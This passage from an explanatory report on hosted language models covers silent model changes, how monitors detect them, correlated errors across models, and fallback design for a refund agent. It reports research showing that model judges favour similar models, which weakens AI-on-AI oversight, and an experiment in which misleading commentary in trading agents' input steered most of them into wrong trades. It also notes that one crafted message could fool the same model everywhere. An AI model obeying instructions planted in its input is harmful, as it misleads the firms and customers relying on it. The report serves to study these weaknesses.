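|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions. But it was much better at detecting small changes, including a single step of extra training. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour. At that rate, collecting the ten readings per period that the benchmark used takes ten hours, so keeping the cost this low delays detection.

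### What hourly checks found

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Two of the changes appeared at both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so there were probably at most 35 separate events.

The researchers compared each day's readings with the previous day's, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They used these thresholds here instead of p-values to avoid many false alarms. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the example above, with an S of 0.15, would not be reported. The study therefore provides little evidence about small changes, although the method can detect them.

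No provider confirmed a change. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, and the other three were at Azure and xAI. Most of the endpoints served models with public weights, but that explains only part of the imbalance. If all the Azure, xAI and OpenAI endpoints served closed models, then closed models had about 0.27 changes per endpoint per year and open ones had about 1.1. Publishing a model's weights evidently does not stop a host from changing how it serves them.

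OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from zero to about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year. The study covered ten providers but not Anthropic or Google, so it could not have detected the faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025.

The main obstacle to wider use is that few endpoints return log probabilities. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did so. Providers can also obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

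### Endpoints that return only text

In February 2026, some of the same researchers published a method that needs only the text of the reply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At a temperature of zero, a model should always return its most likely token, but when two are tied, tiny variations in the computation decide between them, so the answer changes from one request to the next. Even a very small change to the model can break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time.

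The monitor finds these prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, then sends each of the five three times at every check. If an unchanged model is equally likely to answer each prompt with either of two tokens, it gives the same answer to a given prompt three times in a row with probability 1/4. It does so for all five prompts with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so that outcome is strong evidence of a change.

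On a benchmark of nine small models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67.

The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them. The hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers could have learned this from the changelog, but their agents would have kept calling the old name. Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more common.

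The method works better on cheap open models than on the leading closed ones. It fails when a model reasons before answering and the provider hides that reasoning, because the monitor has no access to the first token. It also needs a temperature at or near zero, a setting that is not available on recent Claude models.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by sending more requests. Its monitor collects 800 short replies every few hours and compares them with a baseline. It adds up the evidence across checks instead of treating each as a separate test, which limits false alarms. In trials, it detected a new model or new serving software at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

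In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor found no changes in the model Kimi K2 at Moonshot, its developer. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check of the same model triggered an alarm. When the monitor reported a change at a third host, Parasail, in December, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The researchers publish their results, so one monitor can warn every customer of an endpoint.

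### Substitution behind a gateway

A gateway or reseller can also replace the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes gateways that send all or part of their traffic to a different model through misconfiguration, cost control or misrepresentation. A customer can check for this by comparing the gateway's responses with those from the model's own provider.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so 250 answers form a kind of fingerprint. A check costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method usually detected a complete substitution of one model for another. For some models, a minor difference in settings also triggered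 an alarm.

*AgentProv* (2026) reports the same weakness in other text-based tests, which can wrongly flag an honest provider that adds its own instructions to each request. It proposes comparing which tools the model calls instead. This is closer to what an agent's customers care about, since a refund agent, for example, causes harm through its tool calls.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested cases in which a substitute model answered 10% of requests. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% at each of 26 endpoints without substitution. The routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 began at 0.8% of requests, so a sample of 250 would have contained about two misrouted ones, and these results don't suggest that a monitor would have detected the error.

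### Leading models in 2026

There is less evidence on the models that most businesses pay for. The longest comparison is in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which tested a pinned version of GPT-4.1 on September 14, 2025 and again exactly a year later. Each time, the model received the same 5,400 requests to decide how much to invest in a start-up, with founders who differed only in gender, origin and university.

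The overall pattern of nine biases differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). For example, the bonus for attending an elite university shrank by about a fifth, and a bonus for French names disappeared. None of the nine differences was conclusive on its own after a strict correction for multiple tests. A repeat five weeks after the second date detected no further change, so ordinary variation is less likely to explain the difference over the year.

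If GPT-4.1 did change, the cause could have been new weights, different chips or a new filter, and the replies alone cannot show which. The hourly checks detected no changes at OpenAI in 2025, but this does not contradict the finding, because the change could have come later or been too small to meet their strict rule.

Facchini also repeated the test on newer models after five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, a difference that remained significant after the correction. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell by half, but it had changed almost as much within a single run in September, so Facchini attributes the drop to instability. With only one repeat per model, it is hard to tell how much variation is normal.

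*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of leading models each day on about 100 everyday tasks, at a total cost of about $50 a run. In the second half of August 2026, scores rose and fell from day to day, but no model showed a steady trend. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between July 26 and 27, two days before OpenAI announced changes to the model. The timing is suggestive, but with about 100 tasks, chance can move a score by a few points, and the researchers did not test whether the dip was larger than that.

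### Whether a detected change matters

A sensitive monitor will report changes that don't affect the shop. Parasail's move to new hardware may have been such a change, since the weights could have stayed the same. One of the 37 suspected changes in the hourly study was probably a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens.

A harmful change can also leave the average score unchanged. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) gave Gemini the same 12 classification tasks before and after a known version update. Gemini's overall accuracy was identical, but it got three tasks wrong that it had got right before the update, and three right that it had got wrong. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one measure of a model's bias halved between June and August, although the model's name stayed the same. A related measure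 did not change. After a model change, a refund agent could approve the same number of refunds as before but give them to different customers.

A monitor that reads only the first token misses other changes. If a provider shortened replies at busy times, for example, the first token might not change. Tests that call the endpoint directly cannot detect changes to the harness, so none of them would have detected the three changes behind Claude Code's decline in 2026. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) instead identifies models from their behaviour inside a coding agent, but warns that evidence about a model family does not establish which version or endpoint is in use.

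The shop can cover some of these gaps by replaying old complaints through its own harness, connected to a dummy payment system. If a change made the agent wrongly add delivery charges to 5% of refunds, replaying 60 suitable complaints would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong amount. The shop already knows the correct amounts, so it could recognise the mistake without a statistical test.

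## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

The shop can replay old complaints to detect when its model has started to make mistakes. A second model would help less the more often it makes the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this overlap mostly with exam questions, which have known answers and which hundreds of models have already answered.

### How often two wrong models agree

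*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of answers. The first came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second came from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions.

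Two accurate models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On the Hugging Face questions, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected by chance.

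Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A wrong option can be tempting because it results from a common slip, and people would often choose it too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. The random baseline doesn't account for either effect, so the gap between 13% and 42% overstates how much the models themselves have in common.

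Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair go with more agreement:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same provider | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture (network design) | +7.6 points | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, accuracy had about six times the effect of a shared provider. For the résumé ratings, the effect of a shared provider was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

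Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A customer who bought both would have gained very little diversity.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to test some predictions about algorithmic monoculture. In their first simulation, every firm advertises the same job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same applicants, and 75% would get none. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these exclusions were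 mistakes.

In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and applicants chose between offers. Sharing one model made the applicants whom people rated highest less likely to find a job. Those who were hired ended up at firms they liked better, as Peng and Garg had predicted. Firms did best when each used a recent model from one of five providers. These models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did, but they were also more accurate, and the accuracy mattered more.

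### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that uses all the questions and corrects for how accurate the two models are:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. κ is 0 when the models agree as often as unrelated ones would and 1 when they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model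 gives to each option, so it does not treat a 51% preference and a 49% preference as opposites.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. κ was higher among more accurate models. Harder questions raised κ only slightly, so difficulty alone does not seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion about accuracy, but both teams used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate samples.

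In a further experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged whether written answers were correct, without an answer key. All nine favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

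If the shop has a second model approve its refunds, that model is therefore likely to miss some of the mistakes it would have made itself. Ghanem suggests measuring this by comparing how often the second model misses the first model's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from another source, such as ones an employee has planted. If it misses 30% of the first model's mistakes and 10% of the others, the ratio is three, which suggests that the two models share blind spots.

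### When every model fails

Many firms combine models in one of three ways. A router picks one model for each request, a vote takes the most common answer, and a cascade tries a cheap model first and then a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low. All three return an answer that one of the models gave, so the combined system is wrong whenever every model is wrong. If that happens on a share β of requests, the system can be right on at most 1 − β of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this limit to calculate that the most a firm can gain in accuracy over its best single model is that model's error rate minus β.

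The limit does not apply if the system can produce an answer that none of the models gave, for example by looking up the refund policy, passing the case to a person, or having another model write a new answer.

Researchers more often report ρ, the average correlation between the errors of each pair of models. Chen points out that ρ does not determine β when there are three or more models. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 refund requests wrong, and each pair is wrong together on 10. In both columns below, ρ is (0.10 − 0.20²)/(0.20 × 0.80), or 0.375.

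| Requests out of 100 | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| None wrong | 60 | 70 |
| Best possible accuracy (1 − β) | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 90% | 70% |

The last row assumes that two wrong models give the same wrong answer. In the second case, a perfect router would get every request right, but a vote would do worse than any single model, each of which is right 80% of the time. A low β therefore means that at least one model in the pool gives a good answer, but the firm still needs a way to find it.

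Chen measured β, the share of questions that every model fails, for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, so β was 5.2%. Chen also used the correlations between pairs of models to predict β. A standard statistical model, in which one hidden factor makes some questions harder for every model, predicted 2.1%, and a version that fitted all 2,211 pairs separately predicted 2.3%. There was no gap between measured and predicted β with two models, but it grew as models were added. With all 67, measured β was about 2.5 times the hidden-factor prediction, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 3.4. This suggests that every model fails a small group of questions, which correlations between pairs cannot reveal.

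The result rests on only 17 questions, so β could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best model in the study scored 83.6%, but developers have reported scores above 95% on MATH-500 since early 2025, so some of the 17 failures may come from the way the study ran or marked the test. If five of them did, β would fall to about 3.6%. The result also depends heavily on the statistical method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used an unsuitable type of correlation and found a 32-fold gap.

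Chen repeated the measurement on other tests:

| Test | Questions | All models wrong | β, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics problems | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3% to 7.3%) |
| Programming contests | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6% to 17.6%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% (0% to 3%) |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2% to 22.0%) |

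The last two rows use questions from the same set, GPQA-Diamond. On the 79 questions the models answered in both formats, removing the answer options lowered average accuracy from 66% to 51% and raised the number of questions that every model missed from zero to ten. Five other language models marked the free responses and mostly agreed with one another.

Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random on a four-option question, the chance that all of them would miss is about one in three million. A β of zero on a multiple-choice test should therefore give little reassurance to a firm whose agents write their own answers. When there are only two options, such as when the shop's agent approves or rejects a refund, two wrong models always give the same wrong answer, so comparing their wrong answers reveals nothing.

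β also depends on how many models are in the pool, because adding one can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The 5.2% is for 67 models, and a firm with two would have a higher rate on the same questions.

The gains were hard to get even below the limit. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models, and the best captured only 9% of the possible gain, which could easily have been chance. In another pool, GPT-5-mini read each question with a summary of every model's strengths and sent all the questions to the same model. Majority votes among three models were on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Diversity helped when the models were about equally good. Three such models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average.

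### Programs written by coding agents

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, separately written programs failed on the same inputs. The experiment is now easy to repeat with AI. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, researchers gave the original missile-interceptor specification to agents built from five harnesses and 23 models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and the researchers then ran those programs on a million random inputs.

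Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. This ratio understates the correlation because one program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with its failures account for about 85 of the 115. Among the Rust programs, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected under independence.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that encloses them, so the program wrongly outputs that they do not fit. Agents with different harnesses made this mistake in all three languages.

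The researchers also simulated a majority vote for every trio of programs. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program, since the other 47 failed about 173 times on average. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because at least two of their programs shared a mistake.

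Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 contest problems instead of one. They had 12 models write programs in five languages and discarded the programs that failed basic tests. The average remaining program had an 88% chance of being fully correct. A vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five raised it to 91%.

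Those votes achieved 43% and 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Votes among three programs from the same model achieved only 27%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped. No combination beat the best single model. For example, programs from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS together reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

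Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had less similar failures, which seems to contradict Kim and Goel. The results may differ because Kim and Goel measured whether models choose the same wrong option, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs fail the same tests. Weak models often made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and strong models avoided them. On one problem, four of the 12 models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time. Whether stronger models share more failures may therefore depend on the task. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models of the time, so their study does not show whether the trend continues among them.

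### Forecasts

Some agents have to predict what will happen. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

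Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation between models' errors with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knew anything about the questions. So the high correlation comes partly from events that nobody could have predicted well. It still matters to firms that act on such forecasts, because they would lose money at the same time whatever the reason.

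### Agents in a simulated market

Market prices change when agents trade, unlike exam questions, which stay the same however a model answers. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. Each scenario gave the price of an asset, an estimate of its true value, and information such as recent price movements and analysts' opinions. The researchers calculated how much of each model's trading was explained by the gap between price and value, then compared the unexplained part across models.

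Pairs of more capable models were more alike in their leftover trading. A pair's average capability explained 58% of the variation in similarity when Ross and colleagues measured capability with the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, and 48% when they used Chatbot Arena ratings. Sharing a provider had no significant effect. Ross and colleagues also estimated that averaging the trades of a very large group of such models would remove only about half of the leftover variation.

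This is weak evidence that the provider doesn't matter. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but the experiment used seven, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the 21 results are not independent. The leftover trading includes reasonable reactions to trends and opinions, so it is not necessarily a mistake.

Ross and colleagues then let agents trade with one another for 100 rounds, while the asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each run mixed copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when there were more agents, because the agents acted alike and were right about the value. When the market contained only agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, $1.69 with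 Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The result reversed when every agent received the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. With only agents in the market, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the gap that random traders alone produced. Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three always did so with neutral commentary.

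The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions in the text they receive. Each run used only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture of models would have been less affected by the comments. If the comments had misled all the models, a mixture would not have helped.

The simulation gives little support to Nagaraj and Lee's concern that agents might follow one another more closely under stress. When the true value jumped, the agents pushed the price towards it unless the commentary misled them. But Ross and colleagues did not design the experiment to test herding, and the agents saw prices instead of each other's trades.

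### Agents that try to match or to differ

Agents may also act more or less alike when they have a reason to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, April 2026, revised November) tested this with 16 models and 301 people. Each participant was asked to name something from 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group was rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and a third for differing from one. The table shows how often two people, or two separate copies of one model, gave the same answer.

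| Task | People | Copies of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

The models adjusted their answers to the task. When asked to match, for example, they chose the number 1 in 79% of cases, compared with 6% when any number would do. But they were much worse than people at giving different answers when asked to differ. Results varied widely between models. When trying to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time.

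Pairing different models lowered agreement in all three tasks. When any valid answer would do, agreement fell from 58% to 36%, still far above the 14% for people. Raising the temperature also reduced agreement, but copies of the same model trying to give different answers still did worse than people. Asking a model to list many valid answers and then pick one at random helped too.

An agent's harness should therefore use ordinary code, not a model, to choose the random waiting times that stop agents from all retrying at once after an outage.

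### Whether changing provider helps

These studies seem to disagree partly because some compare different models and others compare different providers. In every row of this table, a higher number means the models acted more alike.

| Study and measure | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| **By provider or harness** | | |
| Chen: correlation between errors, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: correlation between errors, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
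| *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*: pairs of faulty programs that failed on exactly the same inputs | 65% | 55% |
| **By model** | | |
| Chen: correlation between errors, models of similar accuracy | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Nogueira and colleagues: gain from a three-way vote lost to shared failures | 73% | 56% |
| Ballestero and colleagues: same answer when any would do | 58% | 36% |

Using a different model substantially reduces shared mistakes, and choosing one from another provider reduces them slightly more. Kim and colleagues found a similarly small effect for providers. Ross and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because their three pairs are too few to detect a small effect. One likely reason the effect is small is that providers train their models on much of the same public text. Ghanem adds that some models were also built from the same base model or trained on the same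 older model's answers.

A firm that wants a second model to avoid repeating the first one's wrong answers should choose it by testing whether the two make the same mistakes, since the provider's name is only a rough guide. The provider matters much more for outages, because two models from the same company can fail together.

Although better models have been found to make more similar mistakes, a firm that compares two models' answers to catch mistakes can still be better off with them. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 20% of requests. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and in 40% of those cases they give the same wrong answer. Comparing their answers then misses a mistake on 20% × 50% × 40% = 4% of requests. Now suppose two strong models are each wrong on 5% of requests. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and in 60% of those cases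 they give the same wrong answer. The comparison then misses a mistake on only 5% × 60% × 60% = 1.8% of requests, but it misses 36% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 20% for the weak models. The firm is better off with the strong models, but it should trust the comparison less.

The drawback for society is that if many firms move to similar strong models, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will happen at many firms at once.

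### What exam results can show about working agents

Exam results are good evidence that different models share some blind spots, but they are a poor guide to how often working agents will fail together.

Every model in a test gets the same questions, but unrelated shops rarely get the same questions as each other, except during something like a product recall. An attacker could also find a message that fools one model and send it to every shop.

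Researchers also choose questions that models find difficult. Nogueira and colleagues began with 1,651 problems and kept 224, mostly by removing those that were too easy or too hard for the models. Routine refunds may include far fewer cases that every model gets wrong, so a β of 5.2% on competition mathematics can't be used as an estimate for refunds.

An agent also takes many steps, and its harness can prevent or add mistakes. For example, fixed rules can block some wrong refunds, but two models may make the same mistake if both work from the same badly written instructions or outdated policy. Most of the tests described here gave each model a question and recorded one answer, so they don't show which mistakes a harness would prevent or add.

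The models in these studies are also older than those many firms now use. The trend in Kim and Goel suggests that mistakes might be even more alike among the newest models, but neither study included them.

A firm can get a better estimate from its own records. Chen recommends measuring β on a sample of marked requests before paying for a router. If the shop ran 300 old complaints through two models and both were wrong on 12, β would be 4%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 7%. If the two were never wrong on the same complaint, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The shop should also record whether the two models gave the same wrong answer, since comparing their answers would miss only those mistakes. The sample should include complaints from past recalls, because an ordinary month's requests might contain none of the cases that would reach many shops at once.

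## What a fallback has to provide

A second model can take over the shop's refunds when the main model is unavailable, or it can check the main model's refunds for mistakes. A good substitute makes the same decisions as the main model, because the shop has fitted its instructions, tools and staff routines to those decisions, but a good check makes a different decision whenever the main model is wrong.

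Suppose the main model gets 95 of 100 old refund requests right. The shop then runs three other models on the same requests, and each can only approve or reject:

| Out of 100 requests | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the main model | 98 | 90 | 89 |
| Right decision | 95 | 93 | 86 |
| Main model's five mistakes that it exposes | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Main model's right decisions that it disputes | 1 | 6 | 10 |

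Model A is the best substitute, and model B is the best check. A model that did both jobs perfectly would never be wrong, so the shop would use it as the main model.

Model C does neither job well. As a substitute, it would change 11 decisions during an outage, and as a check, it would miss four of the five mistakes. A firm that picks a second provider by name could easily end up with a model like this. Chen found that errors were almost as closely correlated between models from different providers as between models from the same one, so the second provider's model may be a weak check. It may also be a weak substitute if it works badly with the shop's harness.

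If model B normally checks the refunds and also takes over in an outage, it will then be approving its own decisions. The shop needs another check that keeps working during the switch, such as a fixed limit on refund amounts.

### From the first error to the return

If the main model stops responding after the agent has paid seven of the ten customers with faulty lamps, the harness has to detect the failure and decide whether to wait. If it doesn't wait, it has to move the work to the fallback and later move it back.

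The harness notices a missing reply through a timeout. Models often send long replies in pieces, so it needs one time limit for the whole reply and a shorter one for silence between pieces. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) points out that general-purpose retry software cannot measure that silence or tell whether a reply reached its end marker. The harness therefore has to check for the marker, or it may accept a list cut off after six customers as complete. Truncated replies are hard to diagnose afterwards, and attempts to do so were right only 4.3% of the time, according to *agentchaos sdk*, the PyPI page for the AgentChaos testing kit.

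The next step is to retry a few times, with random waits that grow longer. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents, retries after rate limits and temporary faults but never after login failures, refusals or invalid requests. Login failures can still be a reason to switch providers. The gateway described in Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* tries another provider after errors 401 and 403, which indicate a problem with credentials or permissions, and after 404, which can mean that a model no longer exists. A refusal is not a reason to switch, because sending the same request to another model amounts to looking for a less cautious one.

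Retries also need a firm limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 potential endless loops, including one that kept requesting a plan from the model until it could parse the response.

If failures continue, a circuit breaker in the harness opens and stops the calls, so the harness can use the fallback without waiting for a timeout each time. Later the breaker becomes half-open, allows a few test calls, and closes again if they succeed.

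Salesforce's circuit breaker opens when at least 40% of calls to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds. All traffic then goes to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered.

That rule suits a company with heavy traffic, but a shop that makes five calls a minute would reach a 40% failure rate with two failures. At the 5% failure rate that Datadog reported, this would happen about every 45 minutes without an outage, even if failures were independent. A small user should therefore require a minimum number of calls, perhaps 20, before the breaker can open.

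Each endpoint also needs its own circuit breaker. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports that on July 29, 2026, the failure rate for Fable 5 requests in its coding assistant peaked at 21%, while the rate across all the assistant's requests averaged 0.006%. A breaker monitoring total traffic would not have tripped. A breaker for Fable 5 alone would not have tripped either if its threshold were 40%, but three attempts per request would have cut the failure rate to about 1% if the attempts failed independently.

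Before the substitute starts, the harness should finish or look up any action whose outcome is unclear, in this case the seventh payment. It should then send the substitute the task record, including a list of completed actions and the idempotency key for each remaining action.

The substitute also needs to receive work at a rate it can handle. Pandey and Singh once moved 100 simultaneous conversations to a Gemini account limited to 15 requests a minute. Their software retried each conversation every two seconds, making up to 3,000 requests a minute in total, and locked itself out. A queue would have cleared the 100 requests in about seven minutes. *HiveMind* (2026) tested such a queue on a simulated service. With ten or more agents, 72% to 100% failed without coordination, compared with 0% to 18% when a scheduler spaced out their calls.

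When the main model recovers, the harness should send it a small share of new tasks first, then more. Tasks that have already moved should usually finish on the fallback, because moving them back is a second handover with its own risks.

People can also switch providers by hand. GitLab's *AI Gateway*, a set of instructions for the software company's engineers, describes how to move a Claude model between Anthropic, Amazon and Google in about two to five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a normal software release. The two to five minutes start when an engineer begins work, so an outage at night may last much longer.

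### When the gateway is the shared fault

A gateway makes switching faster, but every call passes through it. In the earlier calculation, two independent providers were down together for about 13 minutes a year. A gateway that is down 0.1% of the time would add almost nine hours. The firm would still have less downtime than with a single provider, which is down for 44 hours a year, but the gateway would cause nearly all of it. If the gateway is a hosted service, an outage also cuts off its other customers from all their providers at the same moment.

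A gateway can also damage the work it passes on. An early version of Pandey and Singh's test software kept conversation histories in a shared store. When 100 conversations ran at once, the software mixed fragments of one into another, and the substitute's rate of recalling the right fact fell to about 28%. They fixed the bug but warn that any gateway that stores histories could have the same one. In the shop's case, the agent could refund one customer because of another's complaint.

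The simplest protection is a direct route, where the harness keeps its own credentials for at least one provider and can call that provider without the gateway. The shop has to test this route too, since the credentials may expire unnoticed until the route is needed.

The tools engineers use to switch can also fail. GitLab's procedure needs a password store, the login service Okta and a system for releasing software. A firm with a similar procedure should check that none of these runs only in the cloud it is trying to leave.

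### Seven alternatives compared

| Fallback | Service stops | Errors or delays | Silent change | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in another region | Helps with regional faults | Helps if that region has room | Rarely helps | No help |
| Same model through another cloud | Usually helps | Helps if the firm has capacity there | Helps with some serving faults | Rarely helps |
| Another provider's model | Helps unless they share a supplier | Helps if it has room | Helps once somebody notices | Usually helps |
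| Open-weight model run in-house | Helps | Helps up to the firm's own capacity | Helps once somebody notices | Helps |
| Simpler program | Covers routine cases | Covers routine cases | Covers routine cases | Covers routine cases |
| People | Help until they are overloaded | Help until they are overloaded | Help if they check results | Help until they are overloaded |
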